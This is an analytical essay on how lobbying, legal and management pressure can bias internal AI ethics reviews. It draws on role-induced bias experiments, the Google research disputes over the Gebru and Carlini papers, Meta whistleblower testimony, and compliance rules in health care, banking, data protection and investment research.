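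The bias is probably real, since it appears in several professions and with different measures, but the early laboratory results very likely exaggerate it. Journals tend to publish striking results, and researchers tend to pick cases that leave plenty of room to disagree. The debating study's effect of a few percentage points seems a better guide to the usual size of the bias than the largest courtroom figures.

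### How the bias works

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) examined when the bias arises. They asked 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side, and could look up any piece of evidence as often as they liked. They then predicted how a panel of real judges had decided the case, earning €5 if they were right. In the prosecution group, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% in the defence group.

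The researchers also measured how much weight each student gave to the evidence. Before the students knew about the theft, they rated similar pieces of evidence in harmless everyday stories, on a scale from −500 to 500. They rated the evidence again at the end. Students on the prosecution side marked down the evidence of innocence by 125 points on average, and those on the defence side marked down the evidence of guilt by 55. Both groups hardly changed their ratings of the evidence that helped their own side.

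These changes in weight statistically accounted for the whole difference in predictions, while how often the students looked up each piece of evidence did not explain it. The students had read the inconvenient facts and decided they didn't count for much.

Debaters also thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance explained 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. The kind of discounting that the Bonn students did may explain the rest.

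An AI reviewer would have many chances to discount evidence in this way. Suppose a tester gets a model to give useful advice about a dangerous virus, but only after 40 attempts. The reviewer might reasonably think that no ordinary user would try so hard, that the advice is already in textbooks, or that the next filter will block it. Each of these thoughts could be correct. But even without lying, the reviewer would be biased if such thoughts came more readily about bad results than about good ones.

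Good character therefore offers limited protection, because an honest person will refuse to falsify a result but has no reason to resist a judgement that feels fair. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that surveyed forensic evaluators named willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, and thought their colleagues were more biased than they were themselves, which can't be true of all of them. Outsiders may be better at noticing bias, since the debate judges predicted the debaters' bias fairly well.

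Max Bazerman, Don Moore and colleagues have made a similar argument about auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. If much of an auditor's bias is unconscious, threatening to punish deliberate fraud won't remove it.

Disclosure has a different weakness. If a company stated in every safety report that its reviewers and lobbyists share an executive, readers would know to be careful, but not how much to adjust the risk rating, if at all. They also couldn't correct for a worrying result that the reviewer had dismissed and left out. Disclosure is still worth having because it helps outsiders know where to look, but it doesn't change the reviewer's judgement.

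### Attempts to remove the bias

Researchers have tried paying people to be accurate, warning them and giving them structured methods, but most of these attempts made no clear difference. The exceptions are two older studies cited by Spamann, Babcock and colleagues (1997) and Schweizer (2018), which involved neither lawyers nor questions of law.

| Remedy | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding people that they are now neutral observers | Spamann | No detectable effect |
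| Warning people that their role might bias them | Melnikoff and Strohminger | Bias remained |
| Prize of €50 instead of €5 for accuracy | Schwardmann and colleagues | No clear effect |
| Prize of €100 instead of €5 for accuracy | Engel and Glöckner | Gap of 16 points instead of 14 |
| Comparing rival explanations in a matrix | Otzipka and Volbert | No significant effect |
| Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case | Babcock and colleagues | Bias disappeared |
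| Estimating each probability separately, then seeing the combined result | Schweizer | Bias disappeared |

It is fair to conclude that money and reminders don't reliably solve the problem, but too strong to say that they do nothing. Only 51 of the students who had argued a side saw Spamann's reminder, so the study could have missed some benefit. The €100 prize went to one in ten of the students who answered correctly, which made it worth about €10 on average. With 92 participants, the 16-point gap was itself only borderline statistically significant.

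Taking longer to decide might reduce the bias. In both of the Bonn experiments with prizes, the slower half of the students showed no significant bias. Engel and Glöckner couldn't tell whether the extra time reduced the bias or whether less biased people take longer. If time helps, the launch deadlines that AI reviewers complain about may make them more prone to this bias, as well as leaving them less time to test.

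It is also unclear why writing down weaknesses worked when similar methods failed. Sauerland and colleagues told their mock experts to consider information on both sides, and that did not help. Perhaps people can weigh both sides in their heads and still discount one, whereas writing a list of weaknesses makes them spend time building the other side's case. A company could easily ask reviewers to write the strongest case against release before they give a rating. But the evidence that this works comes from one study of negotiation, which is too little to justify using the method in place of an independent reader.

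### Would AI reviewers show the same bias?

No well-known experiment has randomly assigned AI reviewers to work for advocates and then compared their findings. Applying these results to AI companies therefore takes some guesswork, and the guess should depend on how each company organizes ethics review and lobbying.

The experiments most closely match the case of one person doing both jobs, as Montgomery did when she testified for IBM. Much like Spamann's students, she had to argue for one side and then went back to judging. A tester who never meets an official is more like the forensic experts, except that those experts worked for opposing sides. A tester at Google works for Google whether the team sits in DeepMind or in global affairs, and probably felt some loyalty to the company before the move. None of the experiments compared employees of the same organisation in different departments,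 so they can't show how much bias the transfer itself adds, which could be very little.

The work also differs from the experiments in ways that should reduce the bias. AI testers can repeat a test, or have a colleague repeat it, and get a number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The debaters and law students had to give an opinion once, on a question they couldn't investigate. Some companies set thresholds before they test a model, as Google does for severe risks, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a bad result is acceptable.

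But people still have to decide what the numbers mean. When Microsoft's testers found that prompts about trampolines could produce images of children, somebody had to judge that the problem was small. Somebody also has to judge whether a tester tried hard enough to get dangerous help out of a model. These judgements resemble scoring with the more subjective of the two forensic tools, where the bias was larger. I expect arguing for a position to have little effect on a benchmark score and more on the explanation of why the score is reassuring.

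Colleagues who check the work help most if they have no side themselves. The student judges and the debate judges both ended up with views between those of the two groups of advocates. But a second reviewer who answers to the same head of lobbying has the same reasons as the first to discount a bad result, so the two may agree and both be a little wrong.

These experiments lasted minutes or days, but a reviewer may spend years in a job, and the bias could grow or shrink over that time. Hearing the company's arguments for years might strengthen it, while repeatedly being wrong might weaken it. But AI reviewers rarely get clear feedback about the worst risks. If a reviewer underestimates how much a model would help someone make a weapon, there may be no sign of the mistake for a long time, or ever.

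A shift of a few percentage points would not change the outcome of most reviews, because most products are clearly acceptable or clearly need more work. But it could when a model is close to a threshold, which is also when reviewers have to rely most on judgement.

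## Can managers outside the review team change what it reports?

Managers can change what a company reports about its own products without falsifying a result or biasing a reviewer. Suppose researchers want to find out whether teenagers become dependent on their company's chatbot. A policy manager worried about a child safety bill could suggest that they study adults first. A lawyer could refuse them access to teenagers' chats on privacy grounds. If the researchers did the study anyway, an editor could change "harm" to "effect", and the company could keep the report internal or publish it a month after the vote. It could also move the lead researcher to another project.

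Managers can have good reasons for all of these decisions. Teenagers' chats are private, researchers do sometimes exaggerate, and another project may be more urgent. The best test of an edit is probably whether it made the report more accurate. Outsiders can sometimes check this by comparing the published text with the data or a leaked draft, but they can't make that comparison if nobody asked the research question in the first place.

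The best-documented examples come from Google in 2020 and 2021. They involve researchers who wrote papers about the risks of AI, not staff who reviewed products, so they are better evidence about publication than about decisions to release a model.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of scientists' papers for problems such as trade secrets. The new review asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects. It covered dozens of topics, including bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and software that recommends content, according to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters article in Insurance Journal.

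Because the consultation came before the research, people responsible for Google's reputation could influence which studies happened. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is true, and a company of Google's size probably wants to know when one of its scientists is about to publish on Iran.

Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to show its technology in a bad light in at least three papers. One paper was about recommendation software, which YouTube uses to choose videos for users. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had listed concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published version said that such systems can promote "accurate information,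 fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed every reference to Google products.

In a second paper, the authors softened a passage about Google Translate's mistakes. A careful reader could still have worked out that it made some, because the authors described fixing inaccurate translations as part of their method.

The third paper is the most useful case because one of its authors described the edits. In it, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Approval took more than 100 emails. After the company's review, the authors removed the draft's explanation of how these leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

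In February 2021 Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. They had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", according to the email, which Reuters described in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (BusinessLIVE, 2021). The lawyers also removed mentions of Google technology, the finding about copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google denied trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

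Google's explanation is plausible for "breach", which has a specific meaning in privacy law, but much less convincing for "concerns", which isn't a legal term. The paper still came out with its main result, so other scientists could learn that models leak their training data. But it lost the part a legislator would probably have found most useful, about which laws the leaks might break.

These papers come close to the kind of evidence described at the start, where a finding becomes milder between the draft and the final version without any new test. But managers and lawyers asked for the changes, and Reuters did not identify any of them as lobbyists. The three papers are also a small share of the more than 200 that Google's researchers had published on responsible AI in the previous year, though Reuters could count only the cases that someone leaked.

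Woo's *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies* reports that some Google employees told colleagues who study how people use the company's devices that they had to either remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion or keep it and restrict access to their documents. Woo's source was one person with direct knowledge of the instructions.

### The paper Google asked its authors to withdraw

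Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team of about 12 people. In autumn 2020 they wrote a paper about large language models, with no new experiments, together with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the four risks covered in the draft. Training the models takes a lot of energy and money. The models learn from so much web text that nobody can properly check it for racism and sexism. Work on them draws effort away from research that might produce real understanding, and their fluent writing can fool people. Google was already using one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

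In late November, after the paper had passed an internal review and been submitted to a conference, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's flaws, but told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it.

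According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document suggested no specific edits. Whoever wrote it complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. The last claim was worth testing, and Gebru's team could have asked for the evidence if they had known who made it.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He also said it ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased, and so "didn't meet our bar for publication". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed this email alongside one from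 Gebru, who said that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had sent her only requests for updates.

Dean's email acknowledged that the paper had approval when the authors submitted it, as Vice also reported. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

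Dean may have had a better case on the science. In February 2021 he told staff it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring more accurate figures, which would be a serious fault in a paper about energy use. But authors normally fix a bad citation by revising the paper, and Gebru had written six pages asking how to do that. The draft also mentioned some of the work on more efficient models. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

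Simonite couldn't establish who decided to stop the paper or why. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a rivalry with responsible-AI teams that had closer ties to Google's products. Policy staff knew about the paper, but there is no public evidence that they objected to it. Reuters could not determine whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics review. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that managers outside a research team can stop its work in secret, but it does little to show that lobbyists stopped this paper.

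Mitchell defended the paper with a lobbyist's argument, telling executives that publishing it would support the claim that Google could police itself. Her political judgement was probably better than the executives', since nine Democrats in Congress later wrote to Google's chief executive questioning the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after making sure her team could cope. The same day, she emailed an internal list for women in Google's Brain research group, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and calling its diversity work pointless.

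Gebru had offered to leave on an agreed date, but Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended her employment immediately, partly because of the email to the list. Google says that Gebru resigned, while Gebru says that Google fired her.

The paper may not have been the only cause. Gebru had often challenged Google over its treatment of women and Black employees, and believed it had reviewed her work differently because of who she was. Some colleagues found her too confrontational. Google told Simonite that managers had not been more open about their objections partly because they feared she would spread the feedback inside the company. Their secrecy meant Gebru had to answer criticism she wasn't allowed to read.

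Mitchell then ran a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since she could have broken security rules while gathering evidence for a complaint. Mitchell had also told Reuters in December that Google risked censoring its scientists, so colleagues could easily have concluded that speaking out was dangerous, whatever Google's reasons for firing her.

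Within three months the team had lost both its leaders. Samy Bengio, the manager who had read the criticisms to Gebru, later left for Apple. Changes like these affect what a team studies next, even if nobody intended that. Bender worried about "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research, which is hard to measure because it consists mostly of papers that people decide not to write.

### What Google changed in 2021

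Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it fired Mitchell, and did not disclose its findings. Dean apologised for not handling the situation with more sensitivity. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), the company said it would streamline its process for publishing research, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures and tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, took over the responsible-AI research teams and reported to Dean. A person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg, whose article Fortune published, that Kacholia no longer oversaw those teams.

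At a staff meeting that month, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks. Another executive, Maggie Johnson, said that most papers would not need extra vetting.

Clearer rules let researchers find out whether the company might block a study before they spend a year on it. But a Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google described the new process as more consistent and transparent, and it may well be, but that wouldn't stop a product team from objecting to an unwelcome result.

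Microsoft had handled a similar problem differently in 2018, while Gebru was working there. She and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, published tests showing that software from IBM and Microsoft was nearly perfect at identifying the gender of white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. A Microsoft product manager asked Gebru some questions, but the company did not interfere. Its research lab, which had a reputation for being separate from the business, promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. This is only one paper, but it shows that a company can let its own researcher publish findings that embarrass it.

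### Tighter publication rules at DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, citing seven current and former researchers. The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report at length. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. DeepMind blocked some papers completely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

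According to a summary by Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the rules prevented wasted effort because researchers knew early on what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

A company has a business reason to delay a paper that explains how to build a better model. That reason doesn't apply to a paper showing that Gemini is weak at something, which gives competitors little to copy but might matter to customers. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, so it wasn't only hiding its own faults.

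The researchers described commercial pressure more than a year before Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs. If that team's papers on chatbots now become rarer or milder, the transfer won't be the only possible explanation. A fair comparison would include how DeepMind treated similar papers before the move.

### The Meta researchers' testimony

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied users of Meta's virtual reality products, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta's lawyers had restricted research into dangers to children and suppressed evidence of harm. Their accusation is more serious than Carlini's because it concerns what researchers could collect and keep, as well as what they could publish.

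In an interview in Germany, a teenager told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the team to delete the evidence. Meta answered that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It accused the whistleblowers of using a few selected examples to support a false story, and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety.

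Meta's privacy argument could justify deleting a recording. But a company can still keep a note, without names, that a family reported this kind of abuse, because its safety staff need to know. The number of approved studies leaves out refusals, as Microsoft's count of sensitive-use reviews does. It also doesn't show how many conclusions Meta's lawyers changed.

The Washington Post described internal documents suggesting that Meta advised researchers on sensitive topics to involve lawyers, which could keep their communications confidential, or to describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta reportedly gave this advice after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked its research on teenagers in 2021. The advice resembles the edits that Carlini described at Google. The two companies may have reached similar rules independently because both were worried about legal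 action in the same courts.

### Why lawyers worry about written findings

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A reviewer's report that a chatbot is dangerous for children could help the family of an injured child prove that the company knew about the risk. New Mexico's case against Meta, described earlier, relies heavily on internal messages of this kind.

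Attorney-client privilege generally keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential when their purpose is to get legal advice. It doesn't hide the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email doesn't automatically make the email privileged. But it gives managers a reason to put criticism into legal documents that few people can see. Gebru said the feedback on her paper came in a document marked "privileged and confidential".

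Lawyers have a reasonable case for editing reviews. An engineer who writes that a product "violates" a law may be wrong, and a court could later treat the remark as an admission. Some confidentiality might also make reviews more honest, since people are often blunter when they don't expect an opposing lawyer to read their words.

The public wants the written findings, and the company fears them, because they show what the company knew and when, which nobody else can easily reconstruct. Lawsuits may also discourage testing, because a company that never looked for a problem has no report for anyone to demand. Courts can hold companies responsible for dangers they should have discovered, but it is usually harder to prove that a company should have known about a danger than to show that an email warned it.

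One sensible compromise is for lawyers to edit legal conclusions, such as "the model infringed copyright", but not factual test results, such as "the model reproduced a page of a novel". By Carlini's account, Google's lawyers removed both kinds of statement.

Some companies, such as Microsoft, keep lawyers, lobbyists and reviewers in one division. A lawyer there who wants less in writing may share a boss with a reviewer who wants to record a danger, and that boss may also be worried about pending legislation.

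### How much a withdrawn warning matters

The calculation below uses invented figures to show what happens if reviewers under pressure withdraw some warnings, rather than only changing their wording. Suppose that 10% of AI models are unsafe, and that a review flags 90% of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. The company releases every model without a flag. Managers then persuade the reviewers to withdraw 30% of all flags, and nobody fixes those models. The table shows the results for 2,000 models.

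| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Cleared without pressure | 20 | 1,710 | 1,730 |
| Flags withdrawn under pressure | 54 | 27 | 81 |
| Cleared with pressure | 74 | 1,737 | 1,811 |

Pressure raises the share of cleared models that are unsafe from 1.2% (20 of 1,730) to 4.1% (74 of 1,811). A customer who trusts the review becomes about three and a half times as likely to get an unsafe model, even though the reviewers test everything just as well as before and keep most of their flags.

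The result depends heavily on which flags the managers challenge. If all 81 withdrawn flags were false alarms, the share of unsafe models among those cleared would fall slightly, to 1.1%, and the managers would have improved the review. If all 81 were correct, the share would rise to 5.6%. Managers who question weak evidence are therefore useful, while those who push hardest against the findings that cost the most are dangerous. The quality of the review matters too. If it caught only half of the unsafe models, the same pressure would raise the share from 5.5% to 7.0%, a much smaller proportional increase, because a poor review produces fewer correct flags for managers to remove.

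Real reviews are rarely this simple. Reviewers often ask for a fix instead of blocking a model, and changing "dangers" to "risks" in a paper doesn't by itself lead to a model's release. The cases at Google and Meta give no basis for estimating what share of warnings companies withdraw, so the 30% is a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero.

In the example, 189 flags remain after the withdrawals, and 126 of them are correct, the same two-thirds as before. An investigator who checked only the remaining flags would find the reviewers as accurate as ever. To notice the change, the investigator would have to test some of the cleared models or see the list of withdrawn flags.

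## How do other fields separate reviewers from advocates?

Regulators in health care, banking, data protection and investment research have limited what other work a company's internal reviewers may do. Some also limit who may set the reviewers' pay or read their drafts. No regulator wrote these rules for voluntary ethics review. The rules mostly separate reviewers from lawyers, dealmakers and business managers, and rarely cover lobbyists. But the regulators faced much the same problem as AI companies do, since one employee's honest report can be very expensive for a colleague.

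### Health care

In 2003 several federal agencies were investigating Tenet Healthcare, the second-largest hospital operator in the United States. Christi Sulzbach had until recently been both its general counsel, or top lawyer, and its chief compliance officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenet's Top Legal Counsel Resigns*. The Justice Department had accused Tenet of manipulating its bills to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and of falsely certifying that it followed Medicare's rules. Someone who holds both jobs has to defend the company against an accusation like that while also finding out whether it is true.

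Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Tenet on 8 September that it didn't take "a pig farmer from Iowa to smell the stench of conflict". Sulzbach announced her resignation later that month. Tenet replied that it had already split the two jobs. That seems to be right, since a company press release reproduced by CapEdge said the changes made by its new leadership included a new chief compliance officer who reported directly to a board committee.

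No public evidence shows that the double role caused Tenet's billing problems or the unnecessary heart procedures that doctors at one of its hospitals allegedly performed. Grassley objected largely to how the arrangement looked, but splitting the jobs didn't satisfy him. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley on Tenet Healthcare Replacing Its Top Lawyer* (2003), he pointed out that Tenet wanted a reputation for good care but had recently argued in court that it had no duty to its patients. A defence lawyer may have good reason to argue this, but a compliance officer who believed it would be of little use to patients.

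The US health department's Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud in federal health programmes, issued general compliance guidance in November 2023. That was 20 years after Sulzbach resigned, so Tenet is better treated as an example of the problem than as the direct cause of the guidance. The inspector general advised that a compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial department, and should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. The officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board, according to Compliance Today (2024).

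The inspector general also wanted the officer to have enough money and the right to see any relevant document and interview anyone connected with the organisation. According to *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the officer should not be responsible for treating patients or for billing. This keeps the officer from checking or defending their own work.

The guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *HHS OIG* notes, and no clear legal rule stops a general counsel from also being the compliance officer. The separation becomes binding mainly through corporate integrity agreements, which companies typically sign when they settle fraud cases. Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) says the inspector general had already been requiring the separation in most of these agreements.

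The inspector general can also exclude a hospital from federal health programmes, which few hospitals could survive. Tenet agreed to sell the hospital where the heart procedures took place to avoid this, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley on the Tenet Healthcare Corporation's decision to sell Redding Medical Center* (2003). Yet lawyers still oversee the compliance officer at 15% of organisations, despite the advice against it, according to Kusserow's *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (2023).

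Some experienced lawyers think the split is a mistake. Ben Heineman, General Electric's general counsel for many years, has argued against taking compliance away from the top lawyer. Most serious compliance questions are also legal questions, and a general counsel usually has more influence over the chief executive than a compliance officer does. Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, has questioned whether a separate department does much to change a company's culture. On this view, a split can weaken both jobs, because the compliance officer hears less about the company's plans and the lawyers start to treat ethics as somebody else's responsibility.

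Heineman's argument is strong for a company whose top lawyer is willing to say no. The inspector general has to write for hospitals whose lawyer won't, and mostly sees companies after something has gone wrong, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Neither position is based on a good comparison of hospitals that split the jobs with similar hospitals that didn't.

Of the four fields, health care offers the closest match to a lobbying conflict, because it separates compliance officers from the general counsel, who is an advocate. Under the inspector general's standard, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI could not sit inside the legal division, and Tom Lue could not run both the legal and safety governance teams at Google DeepMind. But part of the case for this separation applies only to lawyers. A lawyer who learns of wrongdoing from a client often has to keep it secret, whereas a compliance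 officer is supposed to report it. Lobbyists have no such duty, so their conflict with reviewers is less severe in that respect.

Another difference is that a hospital's compliance officer can compare a bill with detailed federal rules, while an AI reviewer deciding whether a chatbot should act as a teenager's companion may have no rule to cite. Without one, a manager can more easily dispute the reviewer's answer.

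### Banking

The main international standard for banks is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005). The Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, described the paper as part of its continuing effort to improve how banks operate, and named no scandal or failure as its reason for writing it.

The Committee wanted each bank to have a permanent compliance function. To be independent, the function needs a formal status, a head with overall responsibility, access to information and staff, and freedom from conflicting duties. The Committee would prefer compliance staff to do only compliance work, but accepts that this may not be practical in a small bank.

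A bank undermines its compliance staff if it ties their pay to the results of the business line they check, but the Committee generally accepts pay tied to the results of the whole bank. Under the same rule, an ethics reviewer at an AI company could own company shares but couldn't get a bonus for a Gemini launch. The rule protects the reviewer's independence less at a company that depends on one family of models, because delaying a launch could lower the value of the reviewer's shares.

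Compliance staff normally report to senior managers, but they should also have an escalation right, which guarantees that they can go directly to the board or one of its committees when necessary. The Committee also wanted the board and the bank's supervisor to be told when a head of compliance leaves, and why. Timnit Gebru led a research team, not a compliance department, but a similar rule would at least have required Google to explain her disputed departure to someone outside the company at the time.

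The Committee is much less strict than the US health inspector general about separating compliance from the legal department. It lets a bank place some compliance staff in that department and encourages them to work closely with the business, because that helps them find problems early. The main restriction is that the head of compliance must not run a business line or report to someone who does. The two bodies answer roughly the same question differently, which is a good reason not to treat either structure as obviously correct.

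The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision still listed the 2005 paper as current in August 2026. In July 2015 the Committee restated the need for an independent compliance function in its broader guidance on bank governance, according to Better Regulation's *Principle 9* (2015). It called the function a key part of the "second line of defence", the staff who check the business units but are separate from the internal auditors.

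National supervisors apply the principles, and the Committee itself doesn't punish banks. A bank may organise things differently if it can show that its own approach works. Its internal auditors must also check the compliance staff regularly. Most AI companies' descriptions of their reviews mention no such audit. An internal auditor at an AI company could retest some cleared models or ask for the list of withdrawn warnings.

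Bank compliance is closer in subject matter to AI ethics review than its name suggests. The Committee counts voluntary codes and internal rules of conduct as part of compliance, and expects banks to observe "broader standards of integrity and ethical conduct" that go beyond binding law. An AI company could adopt much of what the paper recommends without waiting for legislation.

But the Committee worried mostly about pressure from people who earn the bank's money. A head of global affairs doesn't run a business line, so Google's transfer of its testers might look like an improvement by this standard. The general rule against conflicting duties could still cover lobbying, though somebody would have to decide that lobbying conflicts with review. Studies of banks' performance can partly show how well the principles work in practice.

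### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. Under Article 38, the organisation may not give the officer instructions about this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Article 38(6) allows the officer to have other duties, provided the organisation makes sure they don't create a conflict of interests.

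Many EU countries and organisations already had data protection officers before the GDPR, and the role did not come out of a single scandal. Courts and regulators have since had to decide which other jobs an officer can hold.

The leading case involved X-FAB Dresden, a German company whose data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The officer, whom the court called FC, held the same data protection role at the parent company and its other German subsidiaries. In December 2017 the companies removed FC as data protection officer at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. FC sued and won in two German courts before the Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for guidance.

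In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that the GDPR does not fundamentally bar a data protection officer from doing other work. But the officer can't have duties that could impair the role, and in particular can't decide why or how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must judge each case on all the circumstances, including the company's structure and policies, so the CJEU left the German court to decide whether FC's two jobs conflicted.

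The alleged conflict was unusual because FC's other job was to represent staff, not managers. A reviewer can lose independence through fear of a boss, but also through loyalty to colleagues. AI companies that protect reviewers only from executives might miss the second risk, for example if a tester is also prominent in a staff campaign against a product.

The CJEU also considered a German law that let a company dismiss its data protection officer only for just cause, even if the reason had nothing to do with data protection. It ruled that countries may give officers this extra protection, but not if it keeps someone in the job who can't do it independently because of a conflict of interest. The same limit seems sensible for AI reviewers, so that a reviewer who takes on lobbying duties can't use job protection to keep both roles.

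Belgium's data protection authority applied the conflict rule more strictly in April 2020. While investigating a company that had sent some customers' electronic invoices to the wrong email addresses, it found that the company's data protection officer also headed its audit, risk and compliance departments. The authority did not name the company in its published decision, but Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020) identified it as Proximus, Belgium's largest telecommunications operator.

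Proximus argued that all these roles were advisory, so the officer never decided how the company used personal data. The regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, rejected this in its *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020). A head of department inevitably decides how that department handles personal data, and nobody can independently check a department they run. The regulator was also concerned that if the officer also ran internal audits, employees couldn't speak to them in confidence.

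It fined Proximus €50,000 and gave the company three months to fix the problem. Proximus had revenue of nearly €3.9 billion in 2019, so the fine equalled less than seven minutes of sales. The order to change probably mattered more than the fine. Proximus told the Belgian technology magazine Computable that it still believed its arrangement was legal but would change the officer's position.

In the same case, Proximus argued that it only needed to inform the officer about data protection matters, not consult them. The regulator replied that telling the officer about a decision afterwards would make the role meaningless, but accepted that in practice the officer had given advice before the final risk decision. DeepMind's testers had a similar worry about their transfer.

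Both cases fit the self-review threat better than the advocacy threat. The central test is whether officers make the decisions they are supposed to check. A lobbyist usually doesn't decide how a model works, so a reviewer who also lobbied might pass that test. The CJEU's wider statement about duties that "could impair" the role would be a better basis for objecting to the combined role.

In guidelines quoted by the Belgian regulator, EU data protection authorities warned that a conflict of interest could arise if an outside data protection officer had to represent the company in court on data protection matters. This is quite similar to a reviewer defending the company's AI before a legislature, although a legislative hearing usually has no judge or opposing lawyer.

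### Investment research

Banks' stock analysts publish reports advising investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, the same banks competed to arrange share sales for many of those companies. An analyst who wrote that a client's shares were overpriced could lose the bank a very profitable deal.

In April 2003, ten large firms settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators, who alleged that investment bankers had improperly influenced analysts. The firms neither admitted nor denied this, but the settlement required them to keep their analysts apart from their bankers. They also agreed to pay nearly $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million for independent research, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Two more firms joined the settlement in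 2004.

FINRA, which Demis Hassabis took as a model for AI regulation, wrote rules for the whole securities industry that separate research analysts from investment bankers. In 2015 it banned bankers from reviewing draft reports on shares, which the earlier rule had only restricted (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *WilmerHale Discusses a Bold New Regulatory Landscape for Research*, 2015). FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* also bars bankers from supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and lets only senior managers outside investment banking set the research budget.

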